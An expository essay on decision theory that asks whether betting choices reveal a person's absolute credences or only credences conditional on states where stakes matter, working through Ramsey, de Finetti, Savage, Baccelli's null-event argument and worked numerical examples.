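# Do choices reveal absolute credences or only conditional ones?

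## Credences, acts and bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by how they guide action, and economists and statisticians have since inferred them largely from choices, especially choices among bets. A known weakness of this method is that an observer learns from a bet only about situations in which the bettor would care about winning or losing. She may think it quite likely that she will end up in a situation where money is worthless to her, with human extinction as the extreme case. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether her choices then reveal the credence she gives to an event outright or only how she divides her belief among the outcomes in which the stakes still matter to her.

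In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80 per cent confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. The possibilities must form a list of which exactly one must hold. Bayesians take credences to obey the laws of probability, so the credences on the list must each be at least zero and must sum to 1. The credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities in which it is true. Someone who gives 0.3 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to cloud without rain and 0.2 to sunshine must therefore give 0.7 to a day without rain. Decision theorists call the possibilities on such a list states, and any set of states an event.

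An act is an option, described by the prize it yields in each state. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes the simplest bet, staking a prize on an event, as an act that yields the better of two prizes in every state where the event happens and the worse one in every other state. A prize can be anything the person may end up with, such as money, a swim or a glass of beer.

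Utility is a number for how much the person wants a prize. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain by comparison with degrees Celsius, so a prize with utility 20 is not twice as good as a prize with utility 10. Differences are another matter: it makes sense to claim that the step from one prize to a second is as large as the step from a third to a fourth. The expected utility of an act combines the two kinds of number:

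expected utility of an act = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(prize in s)

Here P(s) is the person's credence in state s and u is her utility function. A person who maximises expected utility chooses the act for which this sum is largest.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and someone is indifferent between the ticket and $30 in cash. The two options then have the same expected utility for her. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her as the last, dollars can stand in for utility, so 30 = P(rain) × 100, and an observer can infer that her credence in rain is 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general rule, in what it calls a toy version: a person with credence a in a proposition may acceptably pay up to $100 × a for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true.

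The reading depends on two assumptions about money, one of which is that its value is linear. A person with no other savings may find the first $30 far more useful than the next $70. If her utility is the square root of the amount she has, $30 gives her a utility of about 5.5 and $100 gives her 10, so her indifference between $30 and a bet that pays $100 if it rains implies a credence in rain of about 0.55.

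The other assumption is that a dollar is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. Suppose that money has linear value again, but she has to take taxis when it rains, so each dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. Thirty dollars in hand then has a utility of 60 if it rains and 30 if it does not, while the ticket has a utility of 200 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If she is indifferent between the two, then 60 × P(rain) + 30 × (1 − P(rain)) = 200 × P(rain), which gives a credence of about 0.18.

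So the same $30 fits credences of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.18, depending on how she values money. An experimenter can check the first assumption fairly easily, for instance by seeing how she trades a sure sum against an even chance of a larger one on a coin she knows to be fair. The second is harder to check. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the received result that choices among acts identify an agent's beliefs only if the observer assumes, independently of those choices, that her utility does not vary with the state. He also notes that economists often want to measure beliefs where that assumption is doubtful, such as in insurance, medical decisions, legal judgments and house purchases.

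### Absolute and conditional credence

A person's absolute credence in an event is the credence she gives it relative to all the possibilities she recognises. Her conditional credence in A given B is the credence she gives A on the supposition that B holds, usually calculated as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Two people can agree on every conditional credence of a certain kind and still differ widely in their absolute credences. The table gives invented credences for Ines and Marta, two observers of an election with three candidates.

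| | Ines | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Adler wins | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Brandt wins | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Costa wins | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brandt wins, given that Adler loses | 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| Costa wins, given that Adler loses | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |

Marta expects Adler to win, and Ines thinks it unlikely. But both think Brandt is twice as likely to win as Costa, so if they learned only that Adler had lost, they would have the same credences. Under the standard Bayesian rule for new evidence, each would drop her credence in Adler to zero and scale up her other two credences by a common factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

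If Ines and Marta both value money linearly and equally in every state, Ines will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if Brandt wins, and Marta will pay only up to $20, so these prices reveal that their credences differ. Suppose instead that the seller refunds the price if Adler wins. The break-even price x then satisfies 0.60 × (100 − x) = 0.30 × x for Ines and 0.20 × (100 − x) = 0.10 × x for Marta, which gives about $67 in both cases. Neither woman gains or loses anything if Adler wins, so an observer who saw only bets of this kind could not discover that they disagree about his chances.

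### Why not simply ask?

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) contrasts asking someone what she believes with inferring her beliefs from her preferences, which is the standard approach in economics. Part of the motive for inferring them, he explains, is to make sure of finding the beliefs on which she is ready to act. He describes betting as a minimal form of action, in which the bettor tries to benefit from the way the world goes without trying to change it. If the observer knows that she would rather be rich than poor, her willingness to bet on one event rather than another suggests that she thinks it more likely.

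*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs a further reason Ramsey had for measuring belief by action. Ramsey thought it plainly false that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling that a person could observe by introspection, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". The difference between believing more firmly and less firmly seemed to him to lie in how far we would act on the belief. He still allowed introspection a role, but held that a person who judges how strongly she believes something is judging what she would do in hypothetical circumstances. A choice reflects what a person wants as well as what she believes, so measuring belief by action requires separating the two. Ramsey's procedure does this by starting from propositions whose truth makes no difference to the person.

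A cruder argument is that bets are better evidence of belief than talk, because people who only talk lose nothing by being wrong, and they exaggerate, flatter their own side or answer without thinking. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". The forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* reports an exception from the economics blogger Noah Smith, that a bet need not show what the bettor thinks if it hedges a risk she already carries. A farmer who would lose his crop in a drought has reason to buy a ticket that pays in a drought, even at a price above his credence.

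Real stakes also cause problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who so hates the anxiety of having a bet outstanding that she refuses a cheap ticket on something she is nearly sure of. Savage noticed that a real choice can prevent an experimenter from learning more about a person's preferences. If a man who is hot is offered a swim, a shower or a beer and takes the swim, the experimenter can no longer find out whether he would have preferred the shower to the beer. Savage reports a remedy from W. Allen Wallis, in which the man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man receives the one he ranked higher.

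Payment does not guarantee care or honesty, either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, studied the binarized scoring rule, a leading scheme for paying people to report their beliefs. Economists favour it because it should work even for people who dislike risk. Participants were asked to report a probability whose correct value was known, so any other answer was an error. When they received transparent information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40 per cent. This counts against assuming that paid answers are better than unpaid ones. But the errors concern how people respond to a particular scheme, and a better design might prevent them. The problem that concerns Baccelli would remain even for a bettor who understood every offer and never made a mistake.

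### The election expert

Baccelli imagines a general election in a remote country. You have something to gain from predicting the result but know nothing about the country's politics, so you consult a local expert. She believes that a particular candidate will win. You do not know that she regards his election as an irreversible disaster for her country, so much so that she would not care about any payoff she received if it happened. Her bets therefore mislead you about who she thinks will win.

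Suppose the expert shares Marta's credences of 0.70 for Adler, 0.20 for Brandt and 0.10 for Costa, and values money linearly if Adler loses but not at all if he wins. She will pay nothing for a ticket that pays $100 if Adler wins, even though she thinks he probably will. If he wins, the $100 is worth nothing to her, and if he loses, she loses whatever she paid. But she will pay up to about $67 for an ordinary ticket on Brandt, with no refund. She doesn't care what happens to her money if Adler wins, so this ticket is worth as much to her as the ticket with the refund was to Marta. For a ticket on Costa, she will pay about $33.

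On the usual reading, these prices give Adler a credence of 0, Brandt 0.67 and Costa 0.33. They sum to 1, so a check for incoherence would find nothing. A person who really thought Adler had no chance, and who valued money in the ordinary way, would pay exactly the same prices. In this the expert differs from the woman who hates betting, who would visibly refuse to bet on any side of any question.

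Such a bettor need not violate a stricter theory of rationality, as Baccelli shows with a formal version of the story. A man's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and nothing would matter to him if she died. He gives each outcome a credence of one half, and his preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Yet Savage's method returns a credence of 0 in her death, because it treats any event in which no prize makes a difference to him (a null event) as one to which he gives no chance.

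How much this matters depends on why the observer wants the number. An observer who only wants to predict the expert's next bet could use 0 for Adler and never go wrong. Baccelli instead treats identifying beliefs as an end in itself, because we often consult experts to help with our own decisions. The visitor in his story needs the expert's opinion of the election rather than a forecast of her bets, and the number he would infer for Adler from those bets is wrong by 0.70.

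In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, quoted by Tsakas, Savage called the general difficulty serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". That attitude is reasonable for many events. Few people's enjoyment of $100 depends much on tomorrow's weather, so reading a credence of 0.3 from a $30 price is unlikely to be far off. Reading credences from prices this way fails completely for the election expert, and many cases lie somewhere in between.

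A person's choices reveal their absolute credence in an event if every combination of credences and utilities that would produce those choices includes the same credence in that event. Which events does this hold for, and under what assumptions about what the person wants?

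## How Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage get a probability from preferences

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey sketched a method for calculating a person's credences from her preferences. Bruno de Finetti published a simpler method in the 1930s, and Savage published his in 1954. Each method assumes that something keeps its value for the person from one state to another, but the three methods make this assumption in different places.

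### Ramsey's procedure

Ramsey thought measuring belief by money bets was "fundamentally sound", but too narrow and bound to be inexact. His reasons, as Bradley gives them, are that an extra dollar is not always worth the same, that some people like or dislike the excitement of betting, and that the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion, as when a stranger offers suspiciously good odds on rain.

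Ramsey kept the form of a bet but replaced the money with whole courses of the world, each specific about everything the person cares about. She ranks these outcomes and also gambles of the form "B if p is true, C if it is false". Her ranking of the gambles depends on both her credences and her utilities, and the observer starts out knowing neither. To infer them, he has to assume that she maximises expected utility. Ramsey knew that people often don't. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) quotes his comparison of the assumption with Newtonian mechanics, which physicists can still use profitably although they know it to be false.

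The observer begins by looking for a proposition whose probability he can fix before he knows any utilities. Let N be a proposition that makes no difference to anything the person values, for instance that a coin tossed last night in a distant city landed heads. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Suppose she prefers B to C, yet is indifferent between "B if N, C if not" and "C if N, B if not". With v for her utility, this means that

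P(N) × v(B) + (1 − P(N)) × v(C) = P(N) × v(C) + (1 − P(N)) × v(B)

which rearranges to (2P(N) − 1) × (v(B) − v(C)) = 0. B and C are not equally good, so P(N) must be one half.

The observer can now use N to build a utility scale. If the agent is indifferent between A for certain and "B if N, C if not", then A is halfway between B and C in utility. The observer can also compare intervals. If she is indifferent between "A if N, D if not" and "B if N, C if not", then v(A) − v(B) = v(C) − v(D). He can make the scale as fine as he likes by repeatedly halving intervals.

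The last step gives her credence in any other proposition p. He looks for outcomes such that she is indifferent between A for certain and "B if p, C if not", and calculates

credence in p = (v(A) − v(C)) / (v(B) − v(C))

These are the odds at which she would bet on p if the stakes were differences in utility instead of money. The proposition p need not be ethically neutral, but Ramsey added in a footnote that B must include the truth of p and C must include its falsity.

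Suppose again that someone needs taxis when it rains, and that she also dislikes rain. A dry day with no money has utility 0 for her, and each dollar adds 1. A wet day with no money has utility −100, and each dollar adds 2, so a wet day with $100 has utility 100. Her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.25. The observer knows none of this. He assigns utility 0 to a dry day with no money and 100 to a wet day with $100, and then finds three cases in which she is indifferent between two options.

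| She is indifferent between | and | The observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| a dry day with $50 | a wet day with $100 if N, a dry day with nothing if not | a dry day with $50 has utility 50 |
| a dry day with $25 | a dry day with $50 if N, a dry day with nothing if not | a dry day with $25 has utility 25 |
| a dry day with $25 | a wet day with $100 if it rains, a dry day with nothing if not | credence in rain = (25 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.25 |

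He gets the right answer, even though a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain. He would have got it wrong from the price of a ticket. She would swap a ticket that pays $100 if it rains for $40 in cash, since each has an expected utility of 25. On the usual reading, that price implies a credence of 0.40.

The formula builds in some of the laws of probability. If we apply it to not-p instead of p, B and C change places, so the two credences sum to 1 whatever the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the presuppositions of Ramsey's definition. Ramsey later came to see the matter less as psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to the essay, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

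### Is anything ethically neutral?

Elliott explains why Ramsey needed neutral propositions with an example about pets. Suppose that one outcome includes owning a puppy and another owning a kitten, and that the gamble turns on whether puppies, but not kittens, spread disease. The condition of the gamble then changes what the puppy is worth, so the observer can no longer assume that v(B) stays the same when he swaps the outcomes. The swap that identifies a credence of one half works only if B is equally good whether N is true or false. Ramsey therefore assumes here that a prize keeps its value across states, but only across the two states that N distinguishes.

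Ramsey defined neutrality using logical atomism, which he took from Wittgenstein. On this doctrine, the world consists of elementary facts, each of which can vary while all the others stay fixed. Few philosophers now accept it, and Bradley gives a definition that doesn't depend on it. He counts N as ethically neutral if, for every proposition Q compatible with both N and its negation, the person is indifferent between Q, Q-and-N, and Q-and-not-N. He concedes that perhaps no proposition is truly neutral, but thinks some come close enough for such an idealised account.

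Elliott replies that on this definition no proposition comes close to being neutral. Let Q be the proposition that either the coin lands heads and she receives $100,000, or it lands tails and she gets kicked in the shins. Q is compatible with both heads and tails, but she will hardly be indifferent between Q with heads and Q with tails. We can construct a Q like this for any proposition. The example fails if Q must be one of Ramsey's highly specific outcomes, because such an outcome would already settle whether she gets the money. But Elliott sees no good reason to expect that neutral propositions exist even in this weaker sense, and he thinks a definition of belief should not rest on the hope that they do.

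Elliott's own theorem replaces neutral propositions with pairs of equally good worlds. Suppose the agent likes worlds B and B′ equally, and likes C and C′ equally, and that the coin lands heads in B and C′ but tails in B′ and C. If she prefers B to C but is indifferent between "B if heads, C if tails" and "C′ if heads, B′ if tails", the algebra again gives heads a probability of one half. The coin may still matter a great deal to her in other worlds. Elliott has to assume that for any two outcomes there are equally good variants that differ over some proposition she thinks as likely as not. He defends this assumption with the example of coin tosses that nobody noticed or bet on, but allows that some worlds may have no equal in value.

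The resulting numbers lie between 0 and 1 but need not add up as probabilities do. Elliott thinks this is an advantage, because ordinary people are probably not coherent. Ramsey's stronger conclusion, that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, requires more complicated gambles, which he used to define conditional degrees of belief.

### Bets that lapse

Ramsey did not define the degree of belief in p given q as a ratio of two absolute credences. He gave it a measurement of its own. Suppose that the person is indifferent between these two gambles:

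- A if q is true, and D if q is false;
- B if p and q are both true, C if q is true and p is false, and D if q is false.

Her degree of belief in p given q is then (v(A) − v(C)) / (v(B) − v(C)). This is the same expression as before, and the only new element is D, which she receives under either gamble if q is false. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference means that

P(q) × v(A) + P(not q) × v(D) = P(p and q) × v(B) + P(q and not p) × v(C) + P(not q) × v(D)

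The terms in D cancel. Dividing what remains by P(q) shows that the ratio P(p and q) / P(q) is the only fact about her credences that the indifference can reveal. If P(q) and P(p and q) were both a tenth as large, she would still be indifferent between the two gambles.

Ramsey took the result to express roughly the odds at which she would now bet on p, in a bet that is valid only if q is true. He warned against reading it as the credence in p she would have if she came to believe q, because learning q might, for psychological reasons, change her other opinions.

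De Finetti worked with money throughout. A person's prevision for an uncertain sum is the price at which she would agree either to buy it or to sell it, in whatever quantity the other party chose. Her probability for an event is her prevision for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The laws of probability follow from the requirement that nobody can guarantee her a loss by trading with her. In the election between Adler, Brandt and Costa, a ticket on Brandt and a ticket on Costa together pay the same as one ticket on Adler's defeat. If she valued the pair above the single ticket, a trader could sell her the pair, buy the single ticket from her, and keep the difference whoever won.

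To measure conditional probability, de Finetti used a called-off bet, in which both sides get their stakes back if q is false. The refunded ticket in the comparison of Ines and Marta was a bet of this kind. Let x be the price of a called-off ticket that pays $1 if p is true. Its buyer holds the equivalent of two ordinary tickets, one paying $1 if p and q are both true and the other paying x if q is false. So

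x = P(p and q) + x × (1 − P(q))

and therefore x = P(p and q) / P(q), which is why Ines and Marta would pay the same price. To get from that price to either woman's absolute credence in Brandt's victory, an observer must multiply by P(q), her credence in Adler's defeat, and he can learn that only from a bet that stays in force when Adler wins.

De Finetti's prices add up only if money has linear value. Baccelli describes this limitation in terms of risk, saying that the method identifies the beliefs of people who maximise expected utility, provided that they are risk-neutral. Risk neutrality is a fair approximation when stakes are small, because few people value the tenth dollar much less than the first. But de Finetti's method also requires a dollar to be worth the same whichever event occurs. Small stakes don't ensure this, because if a dollar is worth twice as much to someone when it rains,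 a cent is too.

Ramsey's and de Finetti's conditional measurements require a weaker assumption. When q is true, a prize must have the same value whether p is true or false. Its value can be different when q is false, because the person then gets the same thing whichever option they choose.

### Savage's postulates

Ramsey measured utility first and derived credence from it. Savage did the reverse, starting from comparisons of likelihood. In his definition, a person considers one event more likely than another if she would rather have a given prize depend on the first event than on the second. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if Brandt is elected than if Costa is elected considers Brandt's victory more likely.

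Comparisons of this kind give a numerical probability once she can compare the event with a fine enough set of equally likely ones. Suppose she regards the 1,000 tickets in a lottery as equally likely to win. If she would rather stake the prize on Brandt winning than on any 199 tickets, but would rather stake it on any 201 tickets than on Brandt winning, her credence in his victory is about 0.2. Savage's postulates guarantee that she can divide the states as finely as this requires. As Baccelli notes, they imply that there are infinitely many states.

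The third and fourth postulates justify inferring which events she thinks more likely from where she places prizes. Under the third, if she prefers one prize to another outright, she must also prefer it as the prize for any event that is not null, whatever she would get if the event did not happen. Under the fourth, where she places a prize must not depend on which prize it is. If she would rather win $100 on Brandt than on Costa, she must also prefer to win a bicycle on Brandt than on Costa, so long as she wants a bicycle.

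The third postulate thus requires her to rank prizes in the same order in every state that matters to her. The fourth goes further and prevents different stakes from implying different orders of likelihood. Baccelli argues that this postulate is necessary for the measurement but not for rationality. It rules out attitudes to risk that change with the state, such as those of a husband who would become more cautious about money if his wife died. In this respect Savage generalised de Finetti only in part, since his theory allows a person to have any attitude to risk but requires it to be the same in every state.

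Savage proved a representation theorem, which establishes that anyone whose preferences satisfy his full list of postulates chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The theorem also establishes that exactly one probability function can represent her preferences in this way, together with a utility function that is fixed apart from the choice of its zero point and unit.

The probability is unique only among representations in which a prize has the same utility in every state. The woman with the taxi fares satisfies both postulates when the prizes are sums of money, since she prefers more money in any weather, and her choice of which event to stake a sum on does not depend on its size. She would rather stake $100 on rain than on 399 lottery tickets, but would rather stake it on 401 tickets than on rain. Savage's method therefore gives her a credence of 0.40 in rain, which is the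 only probability that fits her choices if a dollar must have the same value in every state. Her real credence of 0.25 fits them equally well, but only with a utility function that varies with the weather, and the theorem does not cover such functions.

A stricter test of consistency would not expose the error. In *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank roughly follow Ramsey's order of work. They use bets on one event to find the outcome halfway in value between two others, and require that bets on a different event give the same midpoint. They offer this requirement partly as a check on the robustness of utility measurements, and it should catch people whose attitude to risk changes with the state. But the woman with the taxi fares chooses among sums of money exactly as someone with a credence of 0.40 and ordinary tastes would,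 so she passes this test and any other that uses only such choices. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) concludes, partly because utility may depend on the state, that the standard axioms do not give the measurement of subjective probability a satisfactory basis in behaviour.

### Worlds as prizes

Hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot one, and any reasonable theory should allow for this. A theory can let the utility of the chocolate vary with the weather, or it can include the weather in the outcome, so that chocolate on a cold evening and chocolate on a hot evening are different prizes. Savage's framework rules out the first option because it gives each prize a single utility. It rules out the second because it counts every assignment of prizes to states as an act. If "chocolate on a cold evening" is a prize, some act must yield it in every state, including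 those in which the evening is hot. Bradley thinks Ramsey's method avoids this problem and regrets that decision theorists have neglected the method, although he finds Savage's theory more impressive as a justification of expected utility.

Ramsey's framework contains no such act. His outcomes already include whether p is true, so a person never has to judge what a wet-day prize would be worth on a dry day. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, argues more generally that if consequences are specific enough to imply the state in which they occur, their utilities already reflect every way the state affects their value. That restriction is consistent with Ramsey's theory but incompatible with the range of acts Savage assumes. Elliott agrees that Ramsey's system does not seem to need constant values or constant acts, and counts this among its main attractions.

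In the last row of the table above, the woman compares a gamble on rain with getting a dry day and $25 for certain. The difficulty is that she is unsure whether tomorrow will be dry, and an experimenter cannot guarantee her a dry day. Any outcome that specifies a whole course of the world settles whether p is true, so nobody can offer it for certain to a person who is still uncertain about p.

Elliott discusses a closely related problem. If B is a complete world in which N is true, then the gamble "C if N, B if not" would yield an N-world if N is false, which is impossible. He suggests that this is why Ramsey, who had introduced his outcomes as complete worlds, added in a footnote that some of them must leave N open. Elliott's own theorem allows only gambles whose outcomes agree with their conditions. But it still requires the person to compare gambles with complete worlds, and worlds in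 which p is true with worlds in which p is false.

Suppose the observer tries to avoid the difficulty by leaving the weather out of his outcomes, so that A is a sum of money, wet or dry. He can now make real offers. He finds a neutral coin and uses it to build a scale for sums of money, on which $0, $40 and $100 lie at 0, 40 and 100. She is indifferent between $40 for certain and $100 if it rains. Ramsey's formula then gives (40 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.40, the same wrong answer as the ticket price and Savage's lottery. The scale measures what $100 is worth to her on average over both kinds of weather, but the bet on rain pays only on wet days, when $100 is worth more to her. Her willingness to compare wet days with dry ones produced the correct 0.25.

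For his evidence, Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who had persuaded the subject of that power. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the persuasion would spoil the measurement, since a woman who believed that the experimenter controlled the weather would no longer give rain a credence of 0.25. Bradley answers that she need not believe this, because she can report what she would prefer if the options were real. He accepts that such reports depend on introspection, and that an observer who relies on them may as well ask her what she prefers instead of watching her choose.

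Baccelli's position explains why this answer does not settle the matter. He places Ramsey in the same school as de Finetti and Savage, and argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices. Applied to Ramsey, his argument implies that treating whole worlds as outcomes does not remove the problem of comparing values across states, because the ranking that the observer takes as given already includes those comparisons. Bradley and Elliott are right that Ramsey need not assume that $100 is worth the same wet or dry, but this is because he assumes a ranking of wet worlds against dry ones, which no choice between available options would reveal. Ramsey's procedure therefore shows how an absolute credence could follow from preferences, but not that it follows from choices.

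Ramsey also needed a rich ranking to prove that his measured credences obey the laws of probability, so he assumed that for any level of value there is a world at that level in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley finds this assumption inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and replaces it with a principle he calls conditionalism: for any propositions P and Q, there is a further proposition R such that P and R together are exactly as good as Q. He argues that however bad a possibility is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it would not be so bad.

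The election expert who regards Adler's victory as an irreversible disaster is a possible counterexample to that principle. No payment would make his victory as good for her as an ordinary day under Brandt. Bradley could answer that R need not be a payment, and that the expert can imagine Adler turning out to govern well. If she thinks that nothing could redeem his victory, conditionalism is false of her and the proof doesn't apply. The formula for a single credence would still apply, since it requires only one outcome in which Adler wins, another of different value in which he loses, and a third that she finds exactly as good as the gamble between the first two. But that third outcome would have to settle who wins the election.

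## The argument that choices fix only conditional credences

In Ramsey's measurement of conditional belief, the person gets the same outcome from both gambles if q is false, so her credence in that case has no effect on which gamble she prefers. Ramsey arranged this on purpose. For the election expert it happens in every bet anyone could offer her, because she would not care about the payoff if Adler won. We can set out the general argument in four steps:

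1. The person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
2. If two acts give equally good results in some state, that state adds the same amount to the expected utility of each, so it cancels when she compares them.
3. Her choice between the two acts therefore depends only on her utilities and on her credences conditional on one of the remaining states.
4. In a certain state D no prize matters to her, so any two acts give equally good results there.

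It follows that none of her choices depends on her credence in D.

### Growth, stagnation and doom

Lena, an investor, thinks the economy faces one of three futures. She gives credence 0.45 to growth, 0.30 to stagnation and 0.25 to doom, a catastrophe after which nothing she could win would be worth anything to her. In the other two states every dollar has the same value. Let act a pay her a_G dollars under growth and a_S under stagnation, and let act b pay b_G and b_S. Under doom either act leaves her at the same utility, c. The difference in expected utility between a and b is

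0.45 × (a_G − b_G) + 0.30 × (a_S − b_S) + 0.25 × (c − c)

The last term is zero, and the rest equals

0.75 × [0.6 × (a_G − b_G) + 0.4 × (a_S − b_S)]

The 0.6 and 0.4 are her credences in growth and stagnation conditional on no doom. The 0.75 is her credence that doom will not happen. It can change the size of the difference between the acts but not its sign, and her choice depends only on the sign.

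Lena will therefore pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is growth, up to $40 for a ticket on stagnation, and nothing for a ticket on doom. Anyone else who thinks growth is one and a half times as likely as stagnation, and who would not care about money after doom, will do the same.

| | Doom unlikely | Lena | Doom very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in growth | 0.594 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
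| Credence in stagnation | 0.396 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Credence in doom | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Price of a $100 ticket on growth | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Price of a $100 ticket on stagnation | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Price of a $100 ticket on doom | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An observer can't learn more from how keen these people are to bet if everything they could give up for the bet would also be worthless to them under doom. A good bet is worth less to the person in the last column, since she expects to benefit from it only one time in ten. But the observer can judge her keenness only by what she would give up for the bet, and the value of those things to her shrinks by the same factor.

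Watching how Lena's choices change as she learns doesn't help either. Suppose she reads a forecast that was three times as likely to appear if growth was coming as if stagnation was. She now considers growth four and a half times as likely as stagnation and will pay about $82 for the ticket on growth, however likely the forecast was to appear in a doomed world. Karni (2007) proves more generally, in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, that if one set of starting credences and utilities can replace another without changing a person's preferences, it can also do so after she has updated on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

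Choices also fail to reveal some conditional credences. Suppose Lena divides her 0.25 credence in doom into 0.20 for nuclear war and 0.05 for an asteroid. Given doom, she thinks war is four times as likely as an asteroid, yet she will pay nothing for a ticket on either. An observer can infer from her bets only her credences conditional on doom not happening.

### Two kinds of null event

For Lena, doom is a null event, one in which no prize makes a difference to her. Savage says a person considers such events "virtually impossible", but Lena considers doom far from impossible. She is indifferent between staking $100 on doom and staking it on an impossible event, such as the economy both growing and stagnating. On Savage's definition of "more likely", she therefore finds neither event more likely than the other. His method gives doom a probability of 0, growth 0.6 and stagnation 0.4.

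The same thing happens with Baccelli's devastated husband, to whom nothing would matter if his wife died. His indifference has two possible explanations. He might be certain that she will survive, although he would care about money if she died. Or he might think that she could well die, and that he would not care about money if she did. Baccelli calls her death cognitively null in the first case and conatively null in the second. In the expected utility formula, a cognitively null event has a credence of zero, whatever the prizes would be worth. A conatively null event can have any credence, but every prize has the same utility in it. Either way, the event adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act, so his preferences are the same in both cases.

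The husband does not violate Savage's third postulate, even though he would be indifferent between any two prizes if his wife died. The postulate covers only events that are not null, and her death counts as null because of that indifference.

Savage came close to drawing Baccelli's distinction. He noticed that if a person is indifferent between all acts, every event is null for that person, including the event that something or other happens. He explained this by saying that the person "simply doesn't care what happens to him", not that the person thinks everything virtually impossible. He found this case uninteresting and excluded it with his fifth postulate, which requires at least one strict preference. Baccelli points out that someone can be indifferent in this way about a single event.

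Baccelli considers it too restrictive to require a strict preference conditional on every event the person thinks possible. In Savage's system, this requirement would also be inconsistent with the other postulates, which imply that each of the infinitely many states is null on its own, much as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board. The theory therefore needs null events, and preferences of the kind it uses cannot show which of them the person gives no credence.

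Baccelli concludes that the usual statement of Savage's theorem, on which preferences determine a single probability function, is wrong even for people who satisfy every postulate. If null events are the only difficulty, an observer can give a null event any credence below 1 and scale the other credences to fit, as long as he preserves the ratios between non-null events. The person's choices then reveal only those ratios. Baccelli found only one earlier statement of this correction to Savage's theorem, by the decision theorist Peter Wakker in 1987.

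Baccelli's wording covers every pair of non-null events, which is slightly too broad. The event "growth or doom" is not null for Lena, because she cares what she gets if there is growth. But "growth or doom" is 1.5 times as likely as stagnation if her credence in doom is zero, and 2.33 times as likely if it is 0.25. The claim holds for events that do not overlap with a null one. Even for those events, preferences fix the ratios of her credences only if a prize is worth as much in one non-null state as in another. Without that assumption, Baccelli argues, preferences show only that a non-null event has some credence above zero.

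### Which premises could fail?

Rejecting the first premise does not by itself defeat the argument, which matters because many decision theorists doubt that people maximise expected utility, or that they should. A weaker assumption is enough. Savage introduces it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and thought that hardly any other principle of decision found "such ready acceptance". In his formal version, if two acts have the same results outside some event, the person's preference between them does not depend on what those results are.

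Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, uses this principle and the assumption that the person ranks all acts consistently to prove that if an event can fail to happen only in null states, her preferences on the supposition that it happens are the same as her preferences overall. Lena's ranking of acts on the supposition that there will be no doom is thus her whole ranking, and it contains no further information about how likely she thinks the supposition is. The proof doesn't assign numbers to beliefs or desires.

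The argument can fail for people who violate the sure-thing principle. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives an example of someone who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. This person calculates each act's expected value under two sets and judges the act by the lower value, a rule called maxmin expected utility.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
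|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| Act b | $36 | $60 | −$36 |
| First set of probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second set of probabilities | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Act a has an expected value of $32 under the first set and $24 under the second. Act b's expected values are $20 and $30. The lower figure is $24 for a and $20 for b, so she chooses a. If she ignores state 3 and rescales the other probabilities, the lower figures become $44 for a and $48 for b, and she chooses b. State 3 therefore affects her choice, even though both acts cost her $36 in it.

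Such choices carry information about a state in which no prize matters, but an observer would struggle to infer a credence from them. If both acts paid her $36 in state 3 instead of costing her $36, the lower figures would be $42 for a and $44 for b, and she would choose b. Her choice depends on how bad state 3 is compared with the prizes, which in Lena's case the observer does not know. If both sets gave state 3 the same probability, state 3 would again cancel out.

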